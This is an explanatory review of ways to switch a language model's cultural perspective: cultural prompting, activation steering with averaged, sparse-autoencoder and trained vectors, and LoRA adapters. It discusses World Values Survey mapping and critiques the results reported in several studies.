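# Activation Steering and Adapters for Switching a Language Model's Cultural Perspective

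## What it means to switch a model's cultural perspective, and where one can intervene

What a large language model writes about religion or strangers is closer to the views of some populations than to those of others. A model's cultural perspective is the knowledge and values its answers express, compared with those of a given population, usually a country. Developers and researchers can switch this perspective in several ways, so that the same model can answer one user from a Norwegian perspective and the next from a Peruvian one.

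Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS) have asked for decades whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. According to Our World in Data's *Trust*, more than 60% of respondents in Norway say most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 10% in Peru. A model that receives the question without any hint of a country will give an answer that fits one of the two countries better than the other. Someone who wants the answer most Peruvians give can intervene at four points.

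The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. Cultural prompting means telling the model which country or culture to answer for. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that began with "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand", followed by the survey question. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. An adapter is a small set of extra trained numbers that works alongside the model's own. The most thorough option is to retrain the whole model, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers originally set by training. Activation steering and adapters act inside the model, as retraining does, but an operator can turn them on for one request and off for the next.

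### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (28 in a small model such as Meta's Llama-3.2-3B). Each layer computes a new list for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. If the trust question offers trust as option A and caution as option B, the model might give "A" 70% and "B" 30%.

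The layers do not overwrite the list as they go. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described each layer as reading from a running total and adding its own result back in. They called this total the residual stream. After layer n it is simply a sum:

h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer n

The residual stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, and the total doesn't show where each contribution came from. Researchers can therefore add a vector of their own, and later layers will process it along with the rest.

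Activation steering does this. At a chosen layer, one replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a fixed direction with as many entries as the activation, and α is the steering strength, which scales v. In a toy example with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (1, 0, −1) and α = 0.3, the steered activation is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2). Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and setting α to zero restores the original model. Researchers usually obtain v by comparing activations on contrasting texts. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) applied the formula to survey values and found that a negative α shifts the answers the opposite way, so a single stored vector can shift them toward either end of a scale.

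An adapter changes the weights' effect instead. Most of a layer's weights sit in matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list into another: x goes in and Wx comes out. Full fine-tuning, which is further training of the whole model, adjusts every entry of W. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. Their product is the change:

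W' = W + BA

If W has k rows and d columns, then B is k by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is much smaller than either k or d. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at first (*BaLoRA*, 2026). After training, one can add BA into W permanently, which adds no computation when the model runs, or keep B and A in their own file and swap in a different pair for a different country.

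Steering in this basic form adds the same αv whatever the text is about, so a question about strangers and a request for a soup recipe receive the same change, although later layers may use it differently. An adapter adds BAx, which depends on the input x. This matters for culture because training can in principle make the adapter reverse the answer about strangers while leaving the recipe almost untouched, though nothing guarantees that it will. Even with r = 1, where the adapter can add only a single direction, the amount it adds still depends on the input.

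### What each method stores, and who can use it

Suppose the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Full fine-tuning changes all 16,777,216 values in W. A rank-16 adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 values. A steering vector is added to the residual stream rather than to W, and needs 4,096 values.

| Point of intervention | What one keeps for each culture | Numbers to store |
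|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A sentence or a longer profile | None |
| Activations, one layer | The vector v | 4,096 |
| Adapter of rank 16, one matrix | The matrices A and B | 131,072 |
| Full weights, one matrix | A new W | 16,777,216 |

The size differences are larger across a whole model, because a model contains many such matrices while steering may change only a few layers. Dang and colleagues steered four in each of their models. If a service covers fifty countries with a model of eight billion weights, at two bytes per number, fifty fully fine-tuned copies take up 800 gigabytes, while fifty sets of four steering vectors take up less than two megabytes. Adapters fall in between, and they also make training less demanding. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports 10,000 times fewer trainable values than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory. A single steering vector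 can express only one direction of change at its layer, and whether that is enough for a country's values has to be tested by experiment.

The methods differ more in the access they require than in the storage they need. Anyone with an account can write a prompt, and Tao and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's GPT models through the company's API, without access to the weights. Steering changes activations while the model runs, and an adapter must be loaded alongside the original matrices, so both require either the weights or a provider that offers the operation. Dang and colleagues used three open models with three to four billion weights each. Some companies offer adapter training on their own machines. One such service is Tinker, whose documentation includes Thinking Machines' *lora primer*.

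Tao and colleagues argued for prompting partly because fine-tuning on cultural data takes resources that few people have. That objection is now much weaker for small open models. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained adapters on survey answers with fewer than 1,200 examples, in under 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Knowledge and values

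When a model starts to answer for Peru, its answers can change in cultural knowledge, cultural values or both. Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a culture, such as its names, food and customs. Cultural values are what its members approve of or prioritize. Either can easily change without the other. For example, a model may name the right dish for a Peruvian holiday and still answer the trust question as most Norwegians would.

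*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorted 20 tests of language models by how they treat culture. Some treat it as knowledge, such as recognising a food or a holiday. Others treat it as preference, meaning shared attitudes that researchers usually collect by survey. There are also tests of how people enact culture in particular situations and tests of stereotyping, but the paper found that most prominent benchmarks focus on knowledge and preference.

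Cultural knowledge and preferences are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues treat NormAd, a test in which a model judges everyday etiquette in different countries, as a test of preferences, whereas *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) describes it as a test of whether a model can apply cultural knowledge. Both readings are defensible, because etiquette reflects what people approve of but is also something a visitor can look up. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2024) puts norms in their own category, separate from both knowledge and values.

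Cultural prompting makes a model's knowledge and values even harder to tell apart. Once the prompt names Peru, "can most people be trusted?" becomes partly a factual question about what Peruvians tell interviewers, which a model can answer correctly from recall. Dang and colleagues also worry that answers to such prompts may show compliance with the instruction rather than a stable value inside the model. It is clearer that a knowledge score cannot substitute for a values score. Many studies of steering and adapters report only a knowledge score, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while it tests "only one thin slice of culture".

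### The World Values Survey and the map

The usual human benchmark for values is the WVS. Its researchers have run successive rounds since 1981 in over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. The questionnaire is long, and many studies of language models reduce it to the Inglehart-Welzel map, a two-axis summary that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from ten of the survey's indicators.

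One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Its questions include how important God is in the respondent's life, how proud the respondent is of their nationality, and whether abortion is ever justifiable. The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. This axis includes the trust question and questions on whether homosexuality is ever justifiable and whether the respondent has signed a petition or might do so. *Inglehart's values*, a question sheet from the Institute for Futures Studies, gives the exact wording of all ten questions. Countries' positions on the map change little relative to one another, though the World Values Survey Association's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also describes a general shift towards secular-rational and self-expression values as populations grow richer and better educated.

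Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual sets of answers to the WVS and its European sister survey. They applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of answers along which respondents differ most, and rotated the first two components to obtain the axes. These two components account for 39% of the variation among individuals. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a figure of about 71% for the variation between societies. The two figures are compatible because averaging over a country cancels much of the difference between individuals, but they mean that the map describes countries better than the people in them.

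A model gets its place on the map by taking the same test:

1. The researcher puts the ten questions to the model and asks for nothing but a number or an option in reply.
2. From each answer the researcher subtracts the human average for that question, and divides by the human standard deviation.
3. The weights from the human analysis turn the ten results into two scores, PC1 and PC2.
4. A fixed rescaling gives the coordinates: 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 for survival versus self-expression, and 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 for traditional versus secular-rational.

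Tao and colleagues repeated this with ten wordings of the prompt for nearly all their models and averaged the results. They measured the misfit as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point. With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o's point was 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, to answer as a typical human, and its point still fell in the map's Catholic European zone. Cultural prompting usually closes part of the gap between a model's point and a country's.

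Because the map compares averages, a model that gave the same ten answers every time could be at distance zero from a country whose people disagree on all ten questions. Nearly all studies of steering and adapters also use countries to represent cultures, a choice that "inevitably flattens intra-country diversity", as *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) acknowledges of its own method.

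The position also depends on how one asks. Put directly, the survey questions often draw a refusal or a noncommittal reply. In the tests by Dang and colleagues, 40% of the answers from Qwen, a Chinese open model, stayed at 5 or 6 out of 10. They therefore rewrote the questions as dilemmas with two options. "How important is religion in your life?" became a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, which the model had to support or oppose. They then ignored the written reply and read off the model's raw scores for the two option letters, z₁ for the option at the secular or self-expressive end and z₂ for the other, and computed

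P = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

P is the probability of the first option when only those two are available. They rescaled P to the range of the original survey question and averaged across dilemmas to obtain a position on the map. All three models came out more secular and more self-expressive than under direct questioning, with their weights unchanged. Coordinates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the questions were in the same form.

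## Steering with a direction taken from contrasting prompts

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", the usual color there. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) presents this as typical. In the paper's account, models already have much local cultural knowledge but default to an English-speaking culture when the prompt names no country. If this is right, a Turkish user does not need a retrained model, because a small change to the activations should bring out that knowledge.

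*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* provides independent evidence for the fallback. It compared models' answers to prompts that named no country with internal profiles of 22 countries. The closest profile was the United States for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%.

### The explicit-implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues measured the problem with 11,974 two-option questions covering Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. One option is always American. The first set of questions asks which of two names is more likely to be the user's (Sergey or Bill), and the second asks which city the user probably lives in (Chicago or Istanbul). The third set, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote, covers food, drink, traditions and laws. The fourth comes from CulturalBench, an existing test, with the country names removed.

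Each question has an explicit version, in English with "I live in Turkey" in front, and an implicit version, in Turkish with no country. The explicit-implicit localization gap is the model's accuracy on the first minus its accuracy on the second. For the United States both versions are in English. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
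|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Aya 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Larger models have smaller gaps, at least outside the American column. But the gap reflects more than a model's cultural defaults. The explicit question is in English and the implicit one is not, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will show a wide gap for Bangladesh whatever its defaults. GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when they gave no country, and these refusals are not evidence that it defaults to American answers.

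The American column is the oddest. When asked the questions in English with no country named, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Its scores in the other four languages were between 53% and 63%. On these questions, the model seems closer to having no preference than to preferring America.

The claim that the model already has the knowledge is better supported. Putting a single local word, such as "Moscow" or "matryoshka", before the question cut Gemma 2 9B's gap for Russia from 39 points to 10. Even stating the language, as in "I am currently speaking Turkish", raised the model's average accuracy from 60% to 84%, compared with 88% when the country was named.

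Newer models have a similar problem. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 a conversation that hinted at the user's country, for example by naming a French shop, and then asked for a temperature or a distance. The best models could name the country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two, but they used that country's units much less reliably. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of this gap in the larger ones. This supports the view that the models have the knowledge, but it also shows that a prompt can get them to use it.

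### Finding the layers with activation patching

To find out where in the model the country starts to matter, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They worked with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the target prompt is in English and says that a common name here is (1) George or (2) Sergey, and the model answers 1. The source prompt is the Russian translation, with the options relabeled A and B. The procedure is:

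1. Run the source prompt and save the last token's activation after a chosen layer.
2. Run the target prompt as far as the same layer, and overwrite its last token's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat for every layer.

Because the two prompts use different labels, the model's answer shows what the copied activation did. If the model still answers 1, the activation had no effect. If it answers A or B, it is repeating the source prompt's answer. If it answers 2, it is still answering the English prompt, since only that prompt uses the label, but it now prefers the Russian name.

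When the researchers patched early layers of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, the model still answered 1, because later layers had access to the rest of the English prompt and could undo the change. When they patched late layers, the model answered with the letter from the source prompt. When they patched the layers in between, the probability of answering 2 rose sharply at about layer 23 and fell at about layer 30. The effect appeared in the same layers, and was stronger, when both prompts were in the local language and only the source prompt named the country. Language and an explicitly named country therefore seem to act at the same depth, but language has the weaker effect.

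Patching replaces the whole activation, thousands of numbers at once. It shows where the information is but not whether a single direction represents it, which steering requires.

### Subtracting the averages

The researchers got that direction from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which subtracts one average activation from another. For Turkey, they used questions on which the sentence "I live in Turkey" turned an American answer into a Turkish one. At a given layer, the steering vector is

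v = average of h with the sentence − average of h without it

where h is the activation of the prompt's last token. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages came from two questions:

| Question | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A name | (1.0, 4.0) | (3.0, 4.2) |
| A city | (2.0, 1.0) | (4.0, 0.8) |
| Average | (1.5, 2.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |

Here v = (2.0, 0). The second number differs a lot between names and cities, but both averages contain the same questions, so it cancels out and v keeps only the change that the sentence makes. Suppose a new prompt asks whether rakı or whiskey is the usual drink, without mentioning a country, and its activation is (1.2, 3.0). Steering with α = 1 changes the activation to (3.2, 3.0). If later layers favor Turkish answers whenever the first number is above 2.5, the model will now choose rakı.

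The researchers added αv at one layer, and only to the tokens the model generated. They tried strengths from −2 to 2 and kept the best layer and strength for each country, which can inflate the results. The best strength was nearly always 2, the top of the range, which makes the added vector twice as large as the average change that the sentence itself makes.

They built three versions of the vector: from English prompts, from translated prompts, and from the name questions alone. The share of local answers in Gemma 2 9B was:

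| Questions | No country | English vector | Translated vector | Names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46.6% | 87.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Names | 55.2% | 73.4% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 91.4% |
| Food, customs, laws | 48.4% | 61.4% | 57.5% | 62.4% | 84.4% |
| CulturalBench | 74.2% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 88.2% |

The English vector closes about three quarters of the gap to the explicit prompt on cities, half on names, and a little over a third on the other two sets. On CulturalBench, the improvement is about the size of the margin of error. Steering thus works best on questions that mostly require identifying the country and worst on those that require knowledge about it.

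The ranking of the vectors is not stable either. The preprint *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reported 42.6% on cities with no country, 79.7% with the translated vector and 68.5% with the English one. The team's results published a year later ranked the two vectors in the opposite order.

A vector built only from first names did as well on cities, food and customs as one built from all four sets, so it must encode more than names. Vectors from English prompts also worked on questions in the other languages, and subtracting them moved answers toward the United States. By contrast, a vector built from the difference between Russian prompts and their English translations, none of which mentioned a country, added only about 7 points on average. The useful direction seems to come from stating the place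 rather than from the language of the prompt.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, built the same kind of vector for Gemma 3 12B after training it to transfer knowledge across languages, which had weakened its local knowledge. Steering at a middle layer raised the model's accuracy on everyday local facts from 46.9% to 48.1%, averaged over six languages. The method worked best deeper in the model, at about layer 28 of 48. Han and colleagues conclude that the training mostly suppresses local knowledge, though steering could not recover all of it. The result fits Veselovsky and colleagues' view, but the gain of 1.2 points is much smaller than 40 points.

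### A universal vector, or only "not American"

Veselovsky and colleagues then tested whether one vector could work for every country. For each country, they averaged the vectors of the other four and applied the result to the country left out. If this "universal" vector works for Turkey, it can't be supplying facts about Turkey, because no Turkish prompt went into it. It would have to steer the model toward something like answering for the place where people speak the prompt's language.

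On the two-option questions, the universal vector raised the score for every country, by 4 points for France and up to 16 for Russia, though less than each country's own vector did. But one option was always American, so a vector that only steered the model away from American answers would raise the score for Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey without encoding anything about the local culture. The paper's appendix makes this explanation more likely, because the best strength for the United States was −2, meaning the researchers had to subtract the universal vector to get more American answers.

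They knew about this problem, so they wrote a five-option version with one answer from each country. In that version, a vector that only ruled out the American answer would leave four options, and a model with no preference among them would be right 25% of the time.

| Country | No country in prompt | Universal vector | Own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 53.7% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
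| France | 23.3% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 86.0% |
| Russia | 28.6% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 91.4% |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 44.1% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| United States | 21.9% | 37.1% | 59.6% | 84.8% |

Russia and Turkey end up well above 25%. The American row is better evidence because the best strength was positive this time, and a direction that only pushed away from America could not have raised the share of American answers. So the universal vector seems to make the model respond more to the language of the question. It is far from enough on its own, and neither vector has much effect for France.

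A country's vector may also be less specific than its name suggests. With the Turkish vector and an English request for a local dish, Gemma 2 9B wrote a recipe for muhammara, which it called a Syrian dip. Asked for a traditional dance, it described the dabke of the Levant. The Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India, and the Russian one produced a borscht that the model labeled Ukrainian. These samples are anecdotal, but they suggest that a vector steers the model toward a region, so its answer can come from a neighboring country.

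In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) subtracted the average activation for Western sentences from the average for Nigerian, Ghanaian, Kenyan or South African ones. They added the resulting vector to Gemma 4 31B's activations as it completed English prompts that named none of these countries. The output was judged to belong to the target country 63 to 81 percentage points more often than with random vectors of the same length, so the effect can't be explained by the size of the disturbance alone. However, another Google model judged the outputs, and the subtraction means that each vector represents "not Western" as well as the target country.

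None of this is evidence about values, because names and cities are cultural knowledge, and the questions in the other two sets are mostly about what is common in a place, not whether the model should endorse it.

Stating a country seems to change value-laden advice more than writing in its language does. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all three, a sentence such as "I am from India" moved the advice further from the baseline than the local language did. However, the baseline was a single set of American answers, and the study used only prompts. To steer values, Dang and colleagues built their vectors differently, from opposed answers to dilemmas that mention no country.

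### Steered and prompted stories

If naming the country works better than steering on nearly every question, why steer at all? Veselovsky and colleagues' answer is that the explicit prompt makes longer writing more uniform and more clichéd. They used 24 open-ended requests, from a bedtime story to a letter from a pirate, and generated 30 responses to each. To measure uniformity they turned each response into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model and averaged the cosine similarity between responses, where a higher number means more alike. For clichés they asked GPT-4o to compare two texts and pick the more stereotypical. The results for Gemma 2 9B, steered at layer 25 with α = 2, were:

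| Language | Similarity: no country | Similarity: country named | Similarity: steered | Stereotype score: country named | Stereotype score: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.359 | 0.125 | 0.114 |
| English | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.156 |
| French | 0.341 | 0.374 | 0.352 | 0.192 | 0.267 |
| Russian | 0.265 | 0.312 | 0.283 | 0.158 | 0.089 |
| Turkish | 0.396 | 0.434 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.103 |

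The steered texts are more diverse than the prompted ones in all five languages, but the differences are small, between 0.02 and 0.05. The English difference is doubtful because a breakdown in the appendix lists 0.297 instead of 0.339 for English texts with the country named.

The stereotype result is weaker. The difference is reversed in French, and it is clearly larger than the margins of error only in English. GPT-4o also rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, but that difference is clearly larger than the margins of error only in Bengali.

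Another reason to be careful with this judge is that it also rated the steered Bengali texts more fluent than the prompted ones, by 89% to 11%. It is hard to see why adding a vector would improve a model's Bengali. In the published English samples, the model turns chatty when the prompt gives the user's country ("Alright, let me whip up something delicious for you"), while the steered recipe has the same plain layout as the ordinary one. This difference may partly explain GPT-4o's ratings. The authors want a study with readers from these cultures.

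Two other studies support their complaint about prompted stories. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries. For almost every country, the model produced the same plot, in which someone lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, generated children's stories for 193 nationalities with five models and found that 9–17% of the vocabulary accounted for the differences between nationalities. Masking those words made the stories more alike, as one would expect if the models were filling in a shared template.

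It isn't clear that steering avoids this. Veselovsky and colleagues observe that their steered texts keep the format of the default ones and add local details, which is close to what Bhatt and colleagues mean by a template. The similarity scores compare responses within one language, so they could be low even if the Turkish and Russian stories shared all their plots.

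## Steering with sparse features and trained vectors

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaged directions are too imprecise to separate neighboring cultures, and the Turkish vector that produced a Syrian dip is an example of this problem. A model represents far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions for different concepts overlap and an average picks up several at once. A vector for Morocco will therefore contain much that also fits Egypt. *YaPO* instead builds the vector from finer parts and trains it on examples of right and wrong answers.

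The same criticism applies to values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) computed one averaged vector per country for Phi-4, using prompts that asked the model to answer as someone from that country who held a given value or its opposite. The paper suggests that one fixed direction is a poor fit for a target with six attributes, though a more careful search for the direction might have done better.

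### Splitting an activation into features

The finer parts come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. In the notation of *LangFIR* (2026), with h for the activation, it has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns h into the feature list f. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder, on the second line, rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Training reduces both the difference between ĥ and h and the sum of the values in f, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few features. Some versions drop the penalty on that sum and keep only the K largest features, or set every feature below a learned threshold to zero. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B turns 2,304 numbers into about 65,000 features,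 of which about 68 are active at a time.

The decoder stores a direction in the residual stream for each feature, so one can steer with a single feature by adding α times its direction to h, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) does. Many features have a recognizable meaning. For example, *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* found one at layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B that responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The feature descriptions come from an automatic labeling service, so they are best read as summaries of what tends to activate a feature.

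### Cultural Embeddings

The same paper builds steering vectors from such features and calls its country profiles Cultural Embeddings. The procedure is:

1. Collect 4,334 short statements about 22 countries. About half come from CANDLE, an existing collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the others, under instructions not to name the country or its cities.
2. Run each statement through the model and record every feature's highest value on any token.
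3. Rank the features by how much they reveal about the country, and keep the top ones until they account for 10% of the total information.
4. Average the kept features over each country's statements to get its profile.
5. Take the target country's profile and subtract the mean profile of the other 21.
6. Pass the difference δ through the decoder to get the steering vector v.

The ranking in step 3 uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing a feature's value a reduces uncertainty about the country c:

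I(A; C) = Σ P(a, c) log [P(a, c) / (P(a) P(c))]

The paper illustrates the procedure with nine invented statements, three each for Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. The table below shows the averages for its four invented features. In the last column, each feature is either on or off.

| Feature | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 bits |
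| Baseball | 0 | 4.33 | 0 | 0.46 bits |
| Tea | 1.67 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.31 bits |
| Breakfast | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0 |

Breakfast reveals nothing about the country and drops out, which leaves three features. To steer toward Japan, one subtracts the average of the other two countries, (0, 2.17, 2.50), from Japan's profile and gets

δ = (4.67, −2.17, −0.83)

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the decoder's directions are (1, 0) for rice, (0, 1) for baseball and (0.6, 0.8) for tea. Then

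v = 4.67 × (1, 0) − 2.17 × (0, 1) − 0.83 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.17, −2.83)

One of the three Japanese statements mentions tea, but tea has a negative weight because the British statements mention it more. The vector steers toward what distinguishes Japan from the other countries, which can differ from what is typical of Japan.

The result is closer to contrastive activation addition (CAA) than it may appear. Decoding is a matrix multiplication, so subtracting average features and then decoding gives the same answer as decoding first and then subtracting the averages. If the researchers had kept every feature and averaged over tokens, they would have recovered almost the same vector as CAA on the same texts. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) likewise describes such methods as extensions of CAA. The SAE mainly adds the ability to discard features that have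 little to do with the country.

That selection depends on the texts. Every CANDLE statement names its country, and when the researchers used CANDLE alone on Gemma 2 2B, 14% of the selected features came from the model's earliest layer, where many features detect words. Adding GPT-4.1's statements cut the share to 0.17%. The selected features can also be crude. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature for Islam is among the top two for both Egypt and Turkey, and Turkey's other top feature is about Middle Eastern cuisine. Russia's top two are about sanctions and international relations.

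### Steered texts against named countries

The researchers tested the vectors on the 24 open-ended requests from Veselovsky and colleagues. They compared steered texts with texts from prompts that began "I am from Thailand" or the equivalent. Two language models judged each pair for faithfulness to the culture and for rarity, meaning how obscure the text's cultural content is. A text won only if both judges preferred it, and disagreements counted as ties.

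On Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country won 48% of comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24%, while on rarity it won 53% and lost 17%. Adding steering to a prompt that named the country won 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity against the prompt alone. By contrast, Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country beat steering on almost every factual question. The two results are compatible because a story can gain local detail from features that would not help the model choose the right answer.

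The win rates probably overstate the advantage of steering over prompting. For each country, the researchers tried four values of α and kept the smallest one at which the steered texts outscored the prompted ones and stayed at least moderately fluent. They apparently did this on the same requests that they used for the final comparison, which favors steering. The prompt is also weak, since it includes where the user is from but no instruction to use local content. Prompting is harder to beat when the instruction is more direct. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) used labeled data to choose SAE features and got much better results than earlier work on AxBench, a general test of steering, but still scored below prompts that told the model to always include the target concept.

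The published samples also suggest that steered text may misrepresent a country's culture. When asked to review an imaginary gadget, the model steered toward India praised a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric-infused aroma. For Egypt, steering combined with naming the country turned a story about a boy and his kite into one about a boy called Ka-Ra, whose kite bears hieroglyphs and the god Horus. The judges rated this as more faithful to Egypt than the story from prompting alone, in which a boy named Youssef flies a kite his grandfather gave him. Egyptian readers might well disagree. A method that amplifies differences between countries should also be expected to produce rare content, which need not be representative.

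Results varied by country. Thailand won 19 of its 25 faithfulness comparisons and lost three, but Egypt won five and lost 11, and Israel won five and lost 10. When the prompt also named the country, Egypt won 13 and lost five, and Israel won nine and lost six. The researchers think these vectors carry relevant knowledge but do not identify the country on their own. Egypt and Turkey share a feature, which is consistent with this explanation.

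Other configurations did worse. On Gemma 2 2B, steering won 37% of rarity comparisons and lost 29%, and its gains in faithfulness were limited. The strongest results came from Gemma 2 9B with 16,000 features per layer and Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000, rather than from the versions with about 130,000. But the larger SAEs did not all fit in memory, so the researchers steered only every fourth layer with them. Their weaker results could be due to the finer features, the fewer steered layers, or both.

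The researchers had used the same profiles to measure how often Gemma 2 9B defaults to the United States or the United Kingdom. Across all target countries, naming the target country lowered the combined US and UK share of answers from 60% to 35.3%, and adding steering lowered it to 23.8%. The measurement of the second drop is partly circular because the researchers used the same profiles to steer the model and to classify its answers.

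### Training the vector

Averaging doesn't test whether the vector produces the right answer. Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO) instead trains the vector, starting from zeros and adjusting it until the steered model prefers good answers to bad ones. The vector is dense, meaning it acts on the activation directly. Bounhar and colleagues' YaPO ("Yet another Policy Optimization") keeps this training objective but moves the vector into the SAE's feature space.

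Take a question with a preferred answer, such as the Moroccan one, and a rejected answer from elsewhere. Let r_w be the logarithm of how many times more likely steering makes the preferred answer, and r_l the same for the rejected one. The loss that training minimizes is

loss = −log σ(dβ(r_w − r_l))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss responds. (The paper's printed formula lacks the minus sign.) With a zero vector, both r's are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 1 and steering doubles the probability of the Moroccan answer while halving that of the other, r_w − r_l is log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

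Training randomly sets d to +1 or −1. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector and rewards the model for preferring the rejected answer. This "bi-directional" training keeps the vector on an axis that separates the two answers in both directions. The weights of the model and the SAE stay fixed.

In YaPO the steered activation is

h' = Dec(ReLU(Enc(h) + dλv)) + (h − Dec(Enc(h)))

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and λ is the steering strength. The first term encodes the activation, adds the vector to the features, removes any negative values and decodes the result. The second term adds back what the SAE loses. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so without this correction, passing h through it would change the model's behavior even with no steering. When v is zero, the two decoded terms cancel and h' equals h.

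ReLU also makes the change depend on the text, which is an advantage over CAA. If three features have values (3, 0, 1) and the vector is (−2, −2, 2), their sum is (1, −2, 3), which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 3). The second feature was already off, so it stays at 0. This means a vector can suppress American food in a text that mentions it without affecting a text that doesn't.

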